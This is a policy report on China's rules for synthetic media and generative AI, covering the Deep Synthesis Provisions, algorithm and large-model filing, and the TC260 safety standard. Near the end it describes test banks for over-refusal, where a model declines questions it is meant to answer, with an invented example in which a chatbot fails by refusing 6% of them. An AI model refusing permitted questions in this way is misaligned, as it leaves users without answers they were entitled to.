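# What China's Early Rules on Synthetic Media Show About Regulating Frontier AI Models

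## Where did China's rules on synthetic media come from?

China issued binding rules on synthetic media, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, which most people elsewhere now call generative AI. The provisions require companies to label synthetic content and screen it for unlawful material, and many companies must also register their algorithms with the state. Chinese regulators have since added stricter rules for chatbots and other generative services open to the public, along with detailed instructions on labels.

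Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have meanwhile turned to frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, so which models count changes as the technology advances. These lawmakers worry that such a model could do serious harm or help someone do it, for example by breaking into computer systems or designing a biological weapon. China's rules grew out of concern about what people see and believe online. A fake video does its damage once someone publishes it, and an inspector can look at it, whereas a model can have a dangerous capability even if no member of the public has ever used it. Even so, lawmakers in both fields use similar tools, such as registration, testing and penalties, and China has used them for several years. This report examines what rules on deceptive content can teach lawmakers about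 regulating dangerous capabilities.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, is the lead author and enforcer of the Chinese rules. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* traces the agency to May 2011, when it began as the State Internet Information Office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, dates it from 2014. His *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) reconstructs how the early rules came about.

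The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) explains that the CAC is both a government institution and a Communist Party organ directly under the Central Committee, an arrangement known in Chinese as "one body with two nameplates". Zhuang Rongwen, the director who signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. These ties give the CAC more weight than an ordinary ministry. In July 2021 it opened its first cybersecurity review, against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York. It barred the company from registering new users during the review, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022).

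Sheehan found that the agency has long experience controlling online content but limited in-house knowledge of AI, so it relies on academics, think tanks and companies. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and sometimes lets them draft parts of the text.

In China's legal system, the CAC's rules are departmental rules, not laws. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and bodies of similar standing issue departmental rules. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (English version, China Daily, 2023), a departmental rule must implement something in a law or a State Council regulation. It cannot by itself reduce citizens' rights or add to their duties.

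The Deep Synthesis Provisions are a departmental rule that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in a joint order with the ministries of industry and public security. Article 1 of the official text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), cites three laws (on cybersecurity, data security and personal information) and one State Council regulation, the Internet Information Services Measures. That regulation is under revision. The CAC's second call for comments on a redraft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), ran until 2 August 2026. The redraft would put the CAC in charge of enforcement over online content nationwide, while the telecoms authority would control market access and the police would handle cybercrime.

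Normative documents, which agencies send out as notices, rank one step below departmental rules. Both the 2019 rules on audio and video and the 2025 Labelling Measures took this form. Rank matters most for punishment, because an agency can create only limited penalties on its own authority. For example, the first draft of the deep synthesis rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), referred regulators to the penalties in existing laws and State Council regulations for most breaches. It set its own fine, of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (then roughly $1,600 to $16,000), only where those laws and regulations provided no penalty, and only for serious cases or for companies that refused to correct the problem. That sum is trivial for a large platform, so the CAC's leverage comes mainly from the higher laws and its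 power to suspend a service.

### A face swap, an app and a labelling rule

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Redditor who, in late 2017, put the faces of famous women onto performers in pornographic films. China had its own case in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from the 1994 television series *Legend of the Condor Heroes* in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of the actress Yang Mi. The clip spread at once, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of the technique. Within two days he had taken it down and apologised.

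The legislature reacted first. It was working on a civil code, and in April 2019 a subcommittee announced new wording for the section on likeness rights, which protect a person's control over the use of their image. The wording barred anyone from using digital fabrication to infringe those rights. According to Sheehan, the subcommittee said that "some ministries" had raised the problem of face-swapping. The National People's Congress passed the code in May 2020, and the clause became binding when the code took effect in January 2021. It lets the person depicted sue, but it doesn't require anyone to tell viewers that a video is fake. Civil law has continued to develop alongside the CAC's rules, and Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reported new rules for the courts in September 2026.

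The app Zao brought face swapping to a mass audience in August 2019. It let users put their own faces into short film clips, and within days it topped the downloads in Apple's Chinese app store. Critics attacked it over privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating it. According to a 2023 article in The Diplomat, regulators ordered the app removed from stores almost as quickly as it had become popular, but Sheehan's longer account doesn't mention such an order.

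On 18 November 2019 the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules for online audio and video, in force from 1 January 2020. Sheehan thinks they were probably a "slapdash" answer to the outcry over Zao. They were certainly quick. But the text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019) already contains much of what came later:

- Providers had to carry out a security assessment when they launched audio or video services that used deep learning or virtual reality and had "media attributes" or a capacity for social mobilisation.
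- Providers and users alike had to put a conspicuous label on "non-real" audio and video made with these techniques, and could not use them to make or spread fake news.
- Providers had to deploy technology to detect fakes. If they found an unlabelled one, they had to stop transmitting it until it carried a label.

The rules did not define "non-real" or say where a label should go, so platforms had little guidance on how to comply. They relied entirely on other laws for penalties. Reuters' report on the announcement, *Starting in 2020, China will require videos created using AI or VR*, noted that the CAC had singled out deepfakes as a concern and that a breach could count as a crime.

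A second regulation followed a month later. It classified online content as encouraged, discouraged or banned and required platforms to set their recommendation systems accordingly. The CAC was also trying to learn about the technology. In early 2019 it had asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and state bodies, to form a committee on AI and online content. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies for examples of software that makes or detects deepfakes.

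### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

For companies, the danger was that a rule against deepfakes would stifle every commercial use of generated media. Tencent had a good deal at stake because it runs streaming platforms, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, as well as the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020 its policy think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, published a report on AI-generated content that proposed replacing the term "deepfake" (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery") with "deep synthesis" (深度合成). The report described "deepfake" as an unscientific term for the whole field that gave the technology a bad name, and "deep synthesis" as neutral.

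The report was more than a public relations exercise. It acknowledged fraud, misinformation and election interference, reviewed American and European bills, and discussed detection methods. It accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but advised governments to be tolerant and not to hurry, arguing that the technology would not erode truth in society.

The term "deep synthesis" did not replace "deepfake" immediately. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025, and its long list of subjects for legislation included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC, which had made itself the obvious regulator for both subjects and now had a mandate from the Party leadership. When the agency published its draft on 28 January 2022, the title referred to deep synthesis. "Deepfake"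 appeared only in the accompanying explanation, which lists the Party's outline as the first reason for the rules, followed by defamation, impersonation and fraud.

It is hard to establish how much of this was Tencent's doing. Sheehan credits Chinese technology companies in the paper's summary with "successfully nudging" regulators towards the milder term, but in the body calls the term's route into the draft a mystery. Tencent's government relations staff may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked up a term already in circulation. The best evidence for Tencent's influence is that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the company's report. Either explanation is consistent with the drafting procedure. A bureau of the CAC writes a text with outside advisers and circulates it within the agency and then among other ministries. The ministries see it again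 after a public consultation.

If Tencent did win the argument over the name, it may also have prompted a broader rule than it would have liked. Officials had been thinking mainly about swapped faces. The report described a much wider range of applications to show how useful the technology could be, and the draft rule was just as broad. Its definition covers text, including question-and-answer dialogue, as well as speech, music, faces, image repair and three-dimensional scenes. Sheehan acknowledges that regulators may have intended a broad rule all along. The breadth soon mattered, because when OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the final provisions were signed, China already had a rule that covered text generators.

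### The rules from 2019 to 2026

The table lists the main instruments by the date on which they took effect.

| In force | Instrument | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | Audiovisual rules (November 2019) | A visible label on "non-real" audio and video |
| 1 January 2021 | Civil Code, likeness clause | A civil claim against digital fabrication of a person's image |
| 1 March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | Algorithm filing in a CAC registry |
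| 10 January 2023 | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Labelling and filing for generated media of all kinds, with duties for suppliers of the technology |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Specific duties for generative services offered to the public in China |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling Measures and a national standard | Exact forms for visible labels and for metadata labels, the machine-readable records inside a file |
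| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | A general article on AI in a national law |
| 15 July 2026 | Interim measures on human-like AI interaction | Limits on emotional manipulation by AI companions and similar services |
| Not in force (draft of 3 April 2026) | Measures on digital virtual humans | Would extend the deep synthesis rules to digital avatars |

The Deep Synthesis Provisions were among the first binding rules anywhere on generative AI, but two of their main duties were older. Labels on synthetic audio and video had been compulsory since January 2020. Algorithm filing began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a user's feed. The Party had clashed over these algorithms with the news app Toutiao, whose founder had said in 2016 that it needed no editor-in-chief. Services had to file if they had "public opinion properties" or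 a capacity for social mobilisation. Most of the later rules use the same test, which depends on a service's possible influence on the public rather than on how capable the underlying model is.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This matters for frontier models because a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without coming under the measures. The 2025 texts addressed the older problem of vague labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the duties, and the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) supplied formats and worked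 examples.

China still had no statute devoted to AI at the start of 2026. In a law firm commentary, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, Jia and Long (2026) observe that regulators have to rely on other basic laws instead. The Cybersecurity Law amendment, which the Standing Committee adopted in October 2025, fills a small part of this gap. Its AI article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are tasks for government, and the article does not itself require developers to file, label or test anything. It does give the CAC a clause on AI in a national law to cite when it writes the next rule.

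Two texts from April 2026 extend the existing approach to new products. One is the measures on human-like interaction, which the CAC and four other agencies published on 10 April, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They cover services that simulate a personality and sustain an emotional exchange with the user. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) describes bans on excessive flattery and on encouraging emotional dependence, alongside the existing requirements for security assessment and algorithm filing.

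A week earlier the CAC had released its draft on digital virtual humans. Li's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026) describes these as virtual figures that imitate human appearance and behaviour, whether they copy a real person or come entirely from an algorithm. An analysis on Mondaq warns advertisers that the draft seems to apply to brands as well as AI developers. Avatar services that meet the public-opinion trigger would have to file their algorithms, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the comments as still under review, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

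## What did the deep synthesis provisions require, and of whom?

The CAC approved the Deep Synthesis Provisions at a meeting on 3 November 2022 and published them on its website on 11 December, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023). Companies then had thirty days before the rules took effect. The provisions have 25 articles, and the legal website China Justice Observer lists them as valid. Most of the duties concern what people make with a service and who sees it, but a smaller number concern the technology itself and also bind the companies that supply it.

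### What counts as deep synthesis

Article 23 gives deep learning and virtual reality as examples of the algorithms it covers, and sorts the technology into six groups:

1. text, including passages, changes of style and question-and-answer dialogue;
2. speech, including text-to-speech and voice conversion;
3. other sound, such as music and background noise;
4. faces and other biometric features in images and video, including face swaps and the manipulation of expressions or posture;
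5. everything else in images and video, including image generation, enhancement and repair;
6. digital characters and virtual scenes, including three-dimensional reconstruction.

The list is open-ended, so a new technique can fall under the rules without an amendment. In DigiChina's translation of the January 2022 draft, the fifth group covered only the editing of existing images. In the final text, the CAC added image generation to that group and digital characters to the sixth. The definition does not depend on a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

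Article 2 applies the provisions to internet information services in China. The official Chinese text includes this territorial limit, but the English text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits it. The provisions do not exempt services sold to businesses, and the law firm Zhong Lun concluded in *CAC Issues Landmark Rule to Rein in Deepfake Misuse* that they could cover companies selling to either businesses or consumers. Purely internal use is probably exempt, as under the later Interim Measures, because it involves no internet information service.

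### Who has which duties

The provisions divide responsibility among four parties. Service providers offer deep synthesis services, and technical supporters help them do so, for example by supplying the model. Users make or spread content with the services. App stores and similar platforms distribute the apps.

The draft used "provider" for any organisation that offered a service or supported one technically. A firm that only licensed out a speech model would therefore have had to verify the identity of its customers' users, screen their prompts and label their recordings. The final text leaves those jobs to the company that runs the service, which is the most important change between the two versions. The final definitions also cover individuals, whereas the draft's providers were all organisations.

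Technical supporters still have several duties, all shared with service providers. They must manage their training data, prompt users to obtain consent for edits to faces and voices, review their algorithms periodically and assess the security of sensitive tools. They must also file their algorithms and cooperate with inspectors. Article 8 also requires providers to conspicuously remind users and technical supporters of their security obligations, even when the provider is a small app company and the supporter is a large model developer.

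Digital Policy Alert's English translation of Article 10 wrongly extends the duty to review prompts and outputs to technical supporters, but the Chinese original imposes it only on providers. The difference determines whether a model supplier must screen its customers' prompts and outputs.

The term "technical supporter" is vague. Zhong Lun points out that the CAC avoided the words "provider" and "supplier", and that a literal reading covers companies that give only limited technical help. The provisions do not mention models that anyone can download. Someone who releases such a model for others to build on could fit the definition, but it's unclear whether the CAC intended that.

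### Identity, content and consent

Article 9 requires providers to verify their users' identities by mobile number, identity card, company registration code or the state's online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish anything. The draft had required verification "according to the law" without naming any methods.

Article 10 imposes the heaviest everyday duty. Providers must use software or human moderators to review what users enter and what the system produces. They must maintain a database of features that help them recognise illegal content and "negative" content, which is discouraged but not necessarily unlawful. When they find either kind, they must deal with it, keep records, report to the CAC or its local offices, and act against the user, with measures that range from a warning to closing the account. The draft of this article did not include the reporting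 duty.

Article 6 of the provisions forbids providers and users from making or spreading fake news, and requires anyone who republishes news made with deep synthesis to take it from a recognised news source. Under Article 11, a provider that discovers false information made with its service must publicly correct it and report it.

If a service can edit faces or voices, Article 14 requires the provider and the technical supporter to prompt the user to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. The draft applied this requirement only to "significant" editing functions, but the CAC removed that limit.

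Article 14 requires the provider only to prompt the user to obtain consent, not to check that the user did. Zhong Lun nevertheless treats the explicit consent of the person depicted as a condition for offering the service, and on that reading a pop-up with a tick box would look inadequate. The provisions give no method for checking consent, and a provider usually has no contact with the person in the photograph.

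The provisions require less for training data. Both companies must keep it secure and follow personal information law where it applies. The draft also required them to handle data legally and properly, but the final article omits this general duty. Article 23 defines training data as labelled or benchmark datasets. Read literally, this definition excludes most of the data used to train large language models, which is mainly unlabelled text.

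### Two kinds of label

Article 16 applies to everything users generate or edit with a service. The provider must use "technical measures" to add a mark that does not interfere with use, and must keep logs. Sheehan describes this mark as a digital watermark. A metadata label would also fit the wording, and later rules adopted that method.

The draft required the mark to let the provider recognise and trace its own content after publication. The final article dropped this requirement, so a mark that disappeared when someone took a screenshot would arguably have complied.

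Article 17 requires a visible label, in a reasonable position, where a service "might cause confusion or mislead the public". It applies to five kinds of service:

- chatbots, writing tools and other services that imitate a person in text;
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identity;
- generated or manipulated images and video of people, including face swaps;
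- realistic immersive scenes;
- any other service that generates or significantly alters content.

Other services need only give users a way to add a visible label and tell them that they may do so.

The condition about confusion was new in the final text, and the CAC did not define it. The wording leaves open whether a company should judge its service as a whole or each output. The same face-swap app may produce both obvious jokes and convincing forgeries. The wording also leaves open when the confusion has to arise. Someone talking to a chatbot knows that a machine wrote the answer, but someone who later reads it on a news site does not.

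The last item on the list adds to the problem. It is so broad that the lighter rule covers little beyond services that make small edits, such as brightening a photograph, and perhaps those whose output would fool nobody. Cautious companies would label almost everything, but others could argue that their users' content was plainly artificial, and the provisions gave inspectors no standard for deciding whether they were right.

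The provisions also did not specify the wording, size or duration of visible labels. The draft had required a notice near the source information for text, a spoken explanation or something similar for audio, and a label in an obvious position for images and video. The final text replaced these instructions with "a reasonable position or location". *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) observed that people often regarded the earlier rules as "high-level principles". The 2025 Labelling Measures supplied the missing formats, but they require visible labels for the services in Article 17's list, so the problem of defining confusion remains.

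Article 18, also new in the final text, forbids any organisation or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or hide either kind of label. The draft had kept the duty from the 2019 audiovisual rules to hold back unlabelled content, but the CAC dropped it. The rules on recommendation algorithms, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), impose a similar duty. Companies must label any unmarked synthetic content they discover before they let it spread further.

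### Filing and security assessment

Article 19 uses the same filing test as the recommendation-algorithm rules, which is whether a service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation. The provisions do not explain either phrase, but the CAC had done so four years earlier in its security assessment regulations, available in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Those regulations cover forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and information sharing, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could incite people to specific action. A face-swap app with a public feed clearly meets this test, but it is less clear whether an app that only saves the clip to the user's phone does.

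Article 19 refers to the recommendation-algorithm rules for the filing procedure. A provider has ten working days from the start of its service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to make public. If the papers are complete, the authorities have thirty working days to register the filing and issue a number, which the provider must display. The written rules therefore allow a provider to register after launch, although the process became stricter in practice.

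The draft would have required every provider to file, whatever its influence on the public. The final text applies the public-opinion test to service providers but is less clear about technical supporters. In CYRILLA's English version, technical supporters must "refer to the preceding paragraph" when they file, which could mean that they follow the same procedure or that they file only if they meet the same test. The test fits them poorly because a model supplier may have no audience of its own. Sheehan found that the CAC added a separate process for technical supporters to its registry when the rules became final.

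The provisions separately require security assessments in two situations. One depends on what a tool can do. Under Article 15, both providers and technical supporters must assess any model or template that can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, or that can produce objects or scenes touching on national security, the nation's image or the public interest. They may do this themselves or hire a professional body. The draft covered only editing tools and left the assessment to the company.

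Article 20 requires a provider to assess its service when it launches a new product or function with public opinion properties. Zhong Lun thinks this is "perhaps" the assessment in the 2018 regulations. If so, the provider must submit its report before launch, and local cyberspace and police authorities review it on paper and can inspect the company in person.

The 2018 regulations list eight matters to assess:

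- security and moderation staff;
- identity checks;
- logs of what users do and post;
- controls on unlawful content in account names, posts and groups;
- protection of personal data, and measures against harmful content and loss of control over social mobilisation;
- handling of complaints;
- arrangements for helping the cyberspace authorities;
- arrangements for helping the police and state security bodies.

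A provider could complete this list thoroughly without learning much about what its model can do, because the assessment covers how well the company controls its users and their content. The Article 15 assessment comes closer to a test of the model, but the provisions set no method or pass mark for it.

### Penalties from other laws

The final provisions contain no fines of their own. The CAC removed the small fine in the draft, and Article 22 instead refers to penalties in "relevant laws and administrative regulations", with heavier punishment for serious consequences. Police can impose penalties for public security offences, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

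To find the penalty for a breach, a company therefore has to look for another law that covers the same conduct. Such a law is easy to find for prohibited content but harder to find for a missing label on a harmless clip. For filing violations, the penalties in the recommendation-algorithm rules seem to apply to deep synthesis services, because those rules define their subject broadly enough to include generative algorithms. A company that fails to file first receives a warning. If it refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, it faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A company that files false information can face the same fine in serious cases.

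One advantage of borrowing penalties from other laws is that the legislature can raise them without amending the provisions. It raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties when it amended the Cybersecurity Law, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins lists failure to remove illegal content among the breaches that now carry higher fines. In serious cases, or where the company refuses to correct the problem, the company can be fined up to 2 million yuan (just under $300,000) and the person directly responsible up to 200,000 yuan, according to CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*.

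The power in Article 21 may be more frightening to a company with a popular app. Authorities that find a relatively large security risk can require the provider and the technical supporter to suspend updates, new registrations or other services until they fix it. The draft assigned inspections only to the CAC's offices, while the final text also involves the telecoms authorities and the police.

### A face-swap app from launch to complaint

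Suppose a company launches an app that lets users put a face of their choice into a film clip. The company licenses the model from another firm, and users can share their clips in a public feed. The table sets out what each party must do, assuming the 2018 regulations govern the assessment of the new service.

| Party | Before launch | At each generation | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company (service provider) | Set up identity checks, content screening and a complaints channel; publish its rules; assess the face-swap tool; submit a security assessment report; prepare the algorithm filing | Confirm that the user has passed the identity check; prompt for consent; review the upload and the result; add both labels; keep logs | Handle the complaint and report the outcome; act on unlawful or negative content and against the user; keep records and notify the authorities; correct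 false information |
| Model company (technical supporter) | Secure its training data; review the algorithm; assess the tool; prepare its own filing | Ensure that users see the consent prompt; no duty to screen or label | No duty to answer the complaint; help inspectors and fix security risks if the authorities intervene |
| App store | Review the app; check its security assessment and filing | No duty | Warn, suspend or remove the app if it has broken the rules |
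| User | Provide real identity details | Inform the person depicted and obtain separate consent; make nothing unlawful; leave the labels in place | Accept any restriction under the law or the service agreement, or appeal |

Suppose a user swaps a colleague's face into a scene without asking, and the colleague complains. The complaints channel must be open to the public, so the colleague doesn't need an account. The app company must handle the complaint promptly, but Article 12 sets no deadline and leaves the company to publish its own. If the clip is unlawful, the company must act on it and report it. The colleague can also sue under the Civil Code's clause on likeness rights.

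The division of labour works less well for duties that the two companies share. Both must manage training data, although the app company may never have seen the data behind a model it licensed. Both must also assess the face-swap tool, and the provisions do not specify whether one can rely on the other's assessment. In practice, the app company would need a contract that gives it access to the model company's documents.

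The timing is also awkward. The app company has ten working days after launch to file its algorithm, but Article 13 requires the app store to check the filing as part of its safety duties, which include a review before the app goes on sale. A store that takes this literally will refuse an app with no filing number, even though the company's ten days have not started.

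## How did filing after launch become approval before launch?

On paper, the duty to file hardly changed between March 2022 and August 2023. The rules on recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launch, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures both reused that procedure. But by the spring of 2024, a company had to let officials test a chatbot before opening it to the Chinese public, although none of the three texts provides for such a test. The company might have to adjust the model several times before officials accepted it.

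### An online form

The CAC published the first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the algorithm adds up the popularity of searches, discussion and sharing and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du (2022) remarked in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an outsider could more or less have guessed this.

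Sheehan and Du then read the registry's user manual and found that companies submit much more than the public sees. A company has to name every open-source and in-house dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the source of the data, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It also has to upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual shows only the titles of some other sections, including one on risks, so Sheehan and Du could not tell how probing the questions were. Some observers had assumed that companies had to hand over code, but Sheehan and Du found no sign of this.

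In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) used official documents and published entries to compare the Chinese registry with Britain's register of government algorithms. They found that a Chinese company registering an algorithm names a person responsible for it, with proof of employment, and reports the product's monthly active users and its protections for minors.

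The self-assessment template varies by type of algorithm. It focuses on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy for recommendation systems, while for generative AI it focuses on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Service providers and technical supporters also fill in different versions, and only the providers' version covers governance of the "content ecosystem". This matches the division of duties in the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

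The registry also settled the small legal question of whether deep synthesis differed from the "generation and synthesis" algorithms in the recommendation-algorithm rules. The law firm Han Kun (2023) points out that the registry's menu treats them as one category.

One company may file the same model twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to businesses. This example comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process, and concluded that algorithm filing was relatively easy and largely a formality.

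### The draft of April 2023 and the final measures

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, available in Chinese and English in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 6 would require a company to submit a security assessment to the CAC under the 2018 regulations and file its algorithm before offering a generative AI product to the public. The Reuters report, *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (Ye, 2023), opened with this requirement.

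Much of the rest of the draft was just as strict. Generated content had to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could promise. Companies also had to be able to ensure that their training data was true and accurate. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to stop it from doing so again, by retraining or similar methods. The draft set the same small fine as the first draft of the deep synthesis rules.

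The CAC and six other government bodies published the final version on 13 July 2023. Zhong Lun compared the two texts article by article and judged the final duties more restrained. The English text in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) bears this out:

- Companies must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, but need not guarantee that it is true.
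- They must still stop and remove illegal content and correct the model, but the three-month deadline has gone. They also have to report the content to the authorities, which the draft had not required.
- The fine has gone. Where other laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue warnings and public criticism, order corrections and, as a last resort, suspend the service.
- The exemption for organisations that do not offer generative AI to the public is new.

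The last change may be smaller than it looks. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft applied to research and development as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence is narrower, and most naturally covers those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public. The final text at least removed the doubt about whether the rules covered research and development that doesn't serve the public.

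Some strict duties survived. Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. They also bear responsibility as the producers of what their models generate, so they cannot claim to be neutral carriers of users' content. The CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against services based abroad that break the rules.

The rule on timing changed most. Article 17 of the final measures requires companies to "carry out" a security assessment under existing state provisions and to file under the recommendation-algorithm rules. It does not mention launch or submitting the assessment to the CAC. It also covers only services that meet the public-opinion trigger, whereas Article 6 of the draft covered every service offered to the public. A reader in the summer of 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the CAC had dropped the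 idea of reviewing models before launch.

### A second review

The CAC kept algorithm filing and added a separate procedure, large-model filing. Lawyers call the two together a "dual registration system". One of them told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

The new review of generative AI grew out of the CAC's older security assessments. An analysis by lawyers on Mondaq traces these to a 2017 regulation on new technologies, which it calls "version 0.5". In the summer of 2023, some lawyers called the emerging review "security assessment 2.0" because officials were falling back on the 2018 assessment, which also involves the police. According to Bit Wise, that arrangement was temporary, and the CAC soon ran the new review alone.

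A company normally completes algorithm filing first, then large-model filing if its product is open to the public. Bit Wise heard conflicting accounts of whether companies apply for large-model filing or wait for the CAC to ask. It was also unclear which products counted as public, and the review may have covered some that companies intended only for business customers.

The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the stages:

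1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and obtains the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
3. It gives the documents and the accounts to the provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model.
4. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model in line with the office's comments, and submits it again. If the model passes, the office forwards the case to the CAC in Beijing.
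5. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review of its own. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number. If not, it has to start the filing again.

The documents include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy and a list of blocked keywords. The company also submits its test questions and the rules it gives to annotators, the people who label training data.

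The guide calls for two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional content controls and one without. A chatbot's answers can look acceptable only because a separate filter catches the worst ones. The second account lets officials see what the model produces without that filter.

The questions officials ask the models are not public, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be central. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. Companies also seem to stay in contact with the CAC after launch, much as social media platforms do.

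Pi and colleagues note that the CAC's manual fully defines the procedure for algorithm filing, while the offline part of large-model filing has no explicit legal basis. The closest may be Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which obliges providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical support. But that article covers the supervision of services in general and does not make a launch depend on the result of an inspection.

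### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

Until 29 February 2024, companies had only a draft from October 2023 to show them what a model had to achieve. That day TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. State bodies and universities wrote it with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Zhipu AI and other companies that offer generative AI models themselves.

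Jia Kai, one of the drafters, explains in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that the document is not compulsory and that its effect depends on how regulators, companies and outside assessors use it. Jia still considers it a turning point, because no national body had previously specified what an AI security assessment should examine. But the document describes its contents as requirements that providers must follow, and providers are expected to submit an assessment report when they file. Companies that need a filing number have little reason to test whether they can ignore these requirements.

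The document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and control over their likeness;
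- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

Each company writes its own bank of test questions. The bank should hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It should update the bank every month and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week.

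Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and national heroes. Without the second bank, a company could do well by making its model decline anything that sounded political.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot using the smallest samples the document allows. The results in this example are invented.

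| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Example result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check the answers for all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of risks | 913 clean answers (91.3%) | Pass |
| Software checks answers for keywords | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 941 clean answers (94.1%) | Pass |
| A classification model checks answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 904 clean answers (90.4%) | Pass |
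| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refusals (96%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 18 refusals (6%) | Fail |

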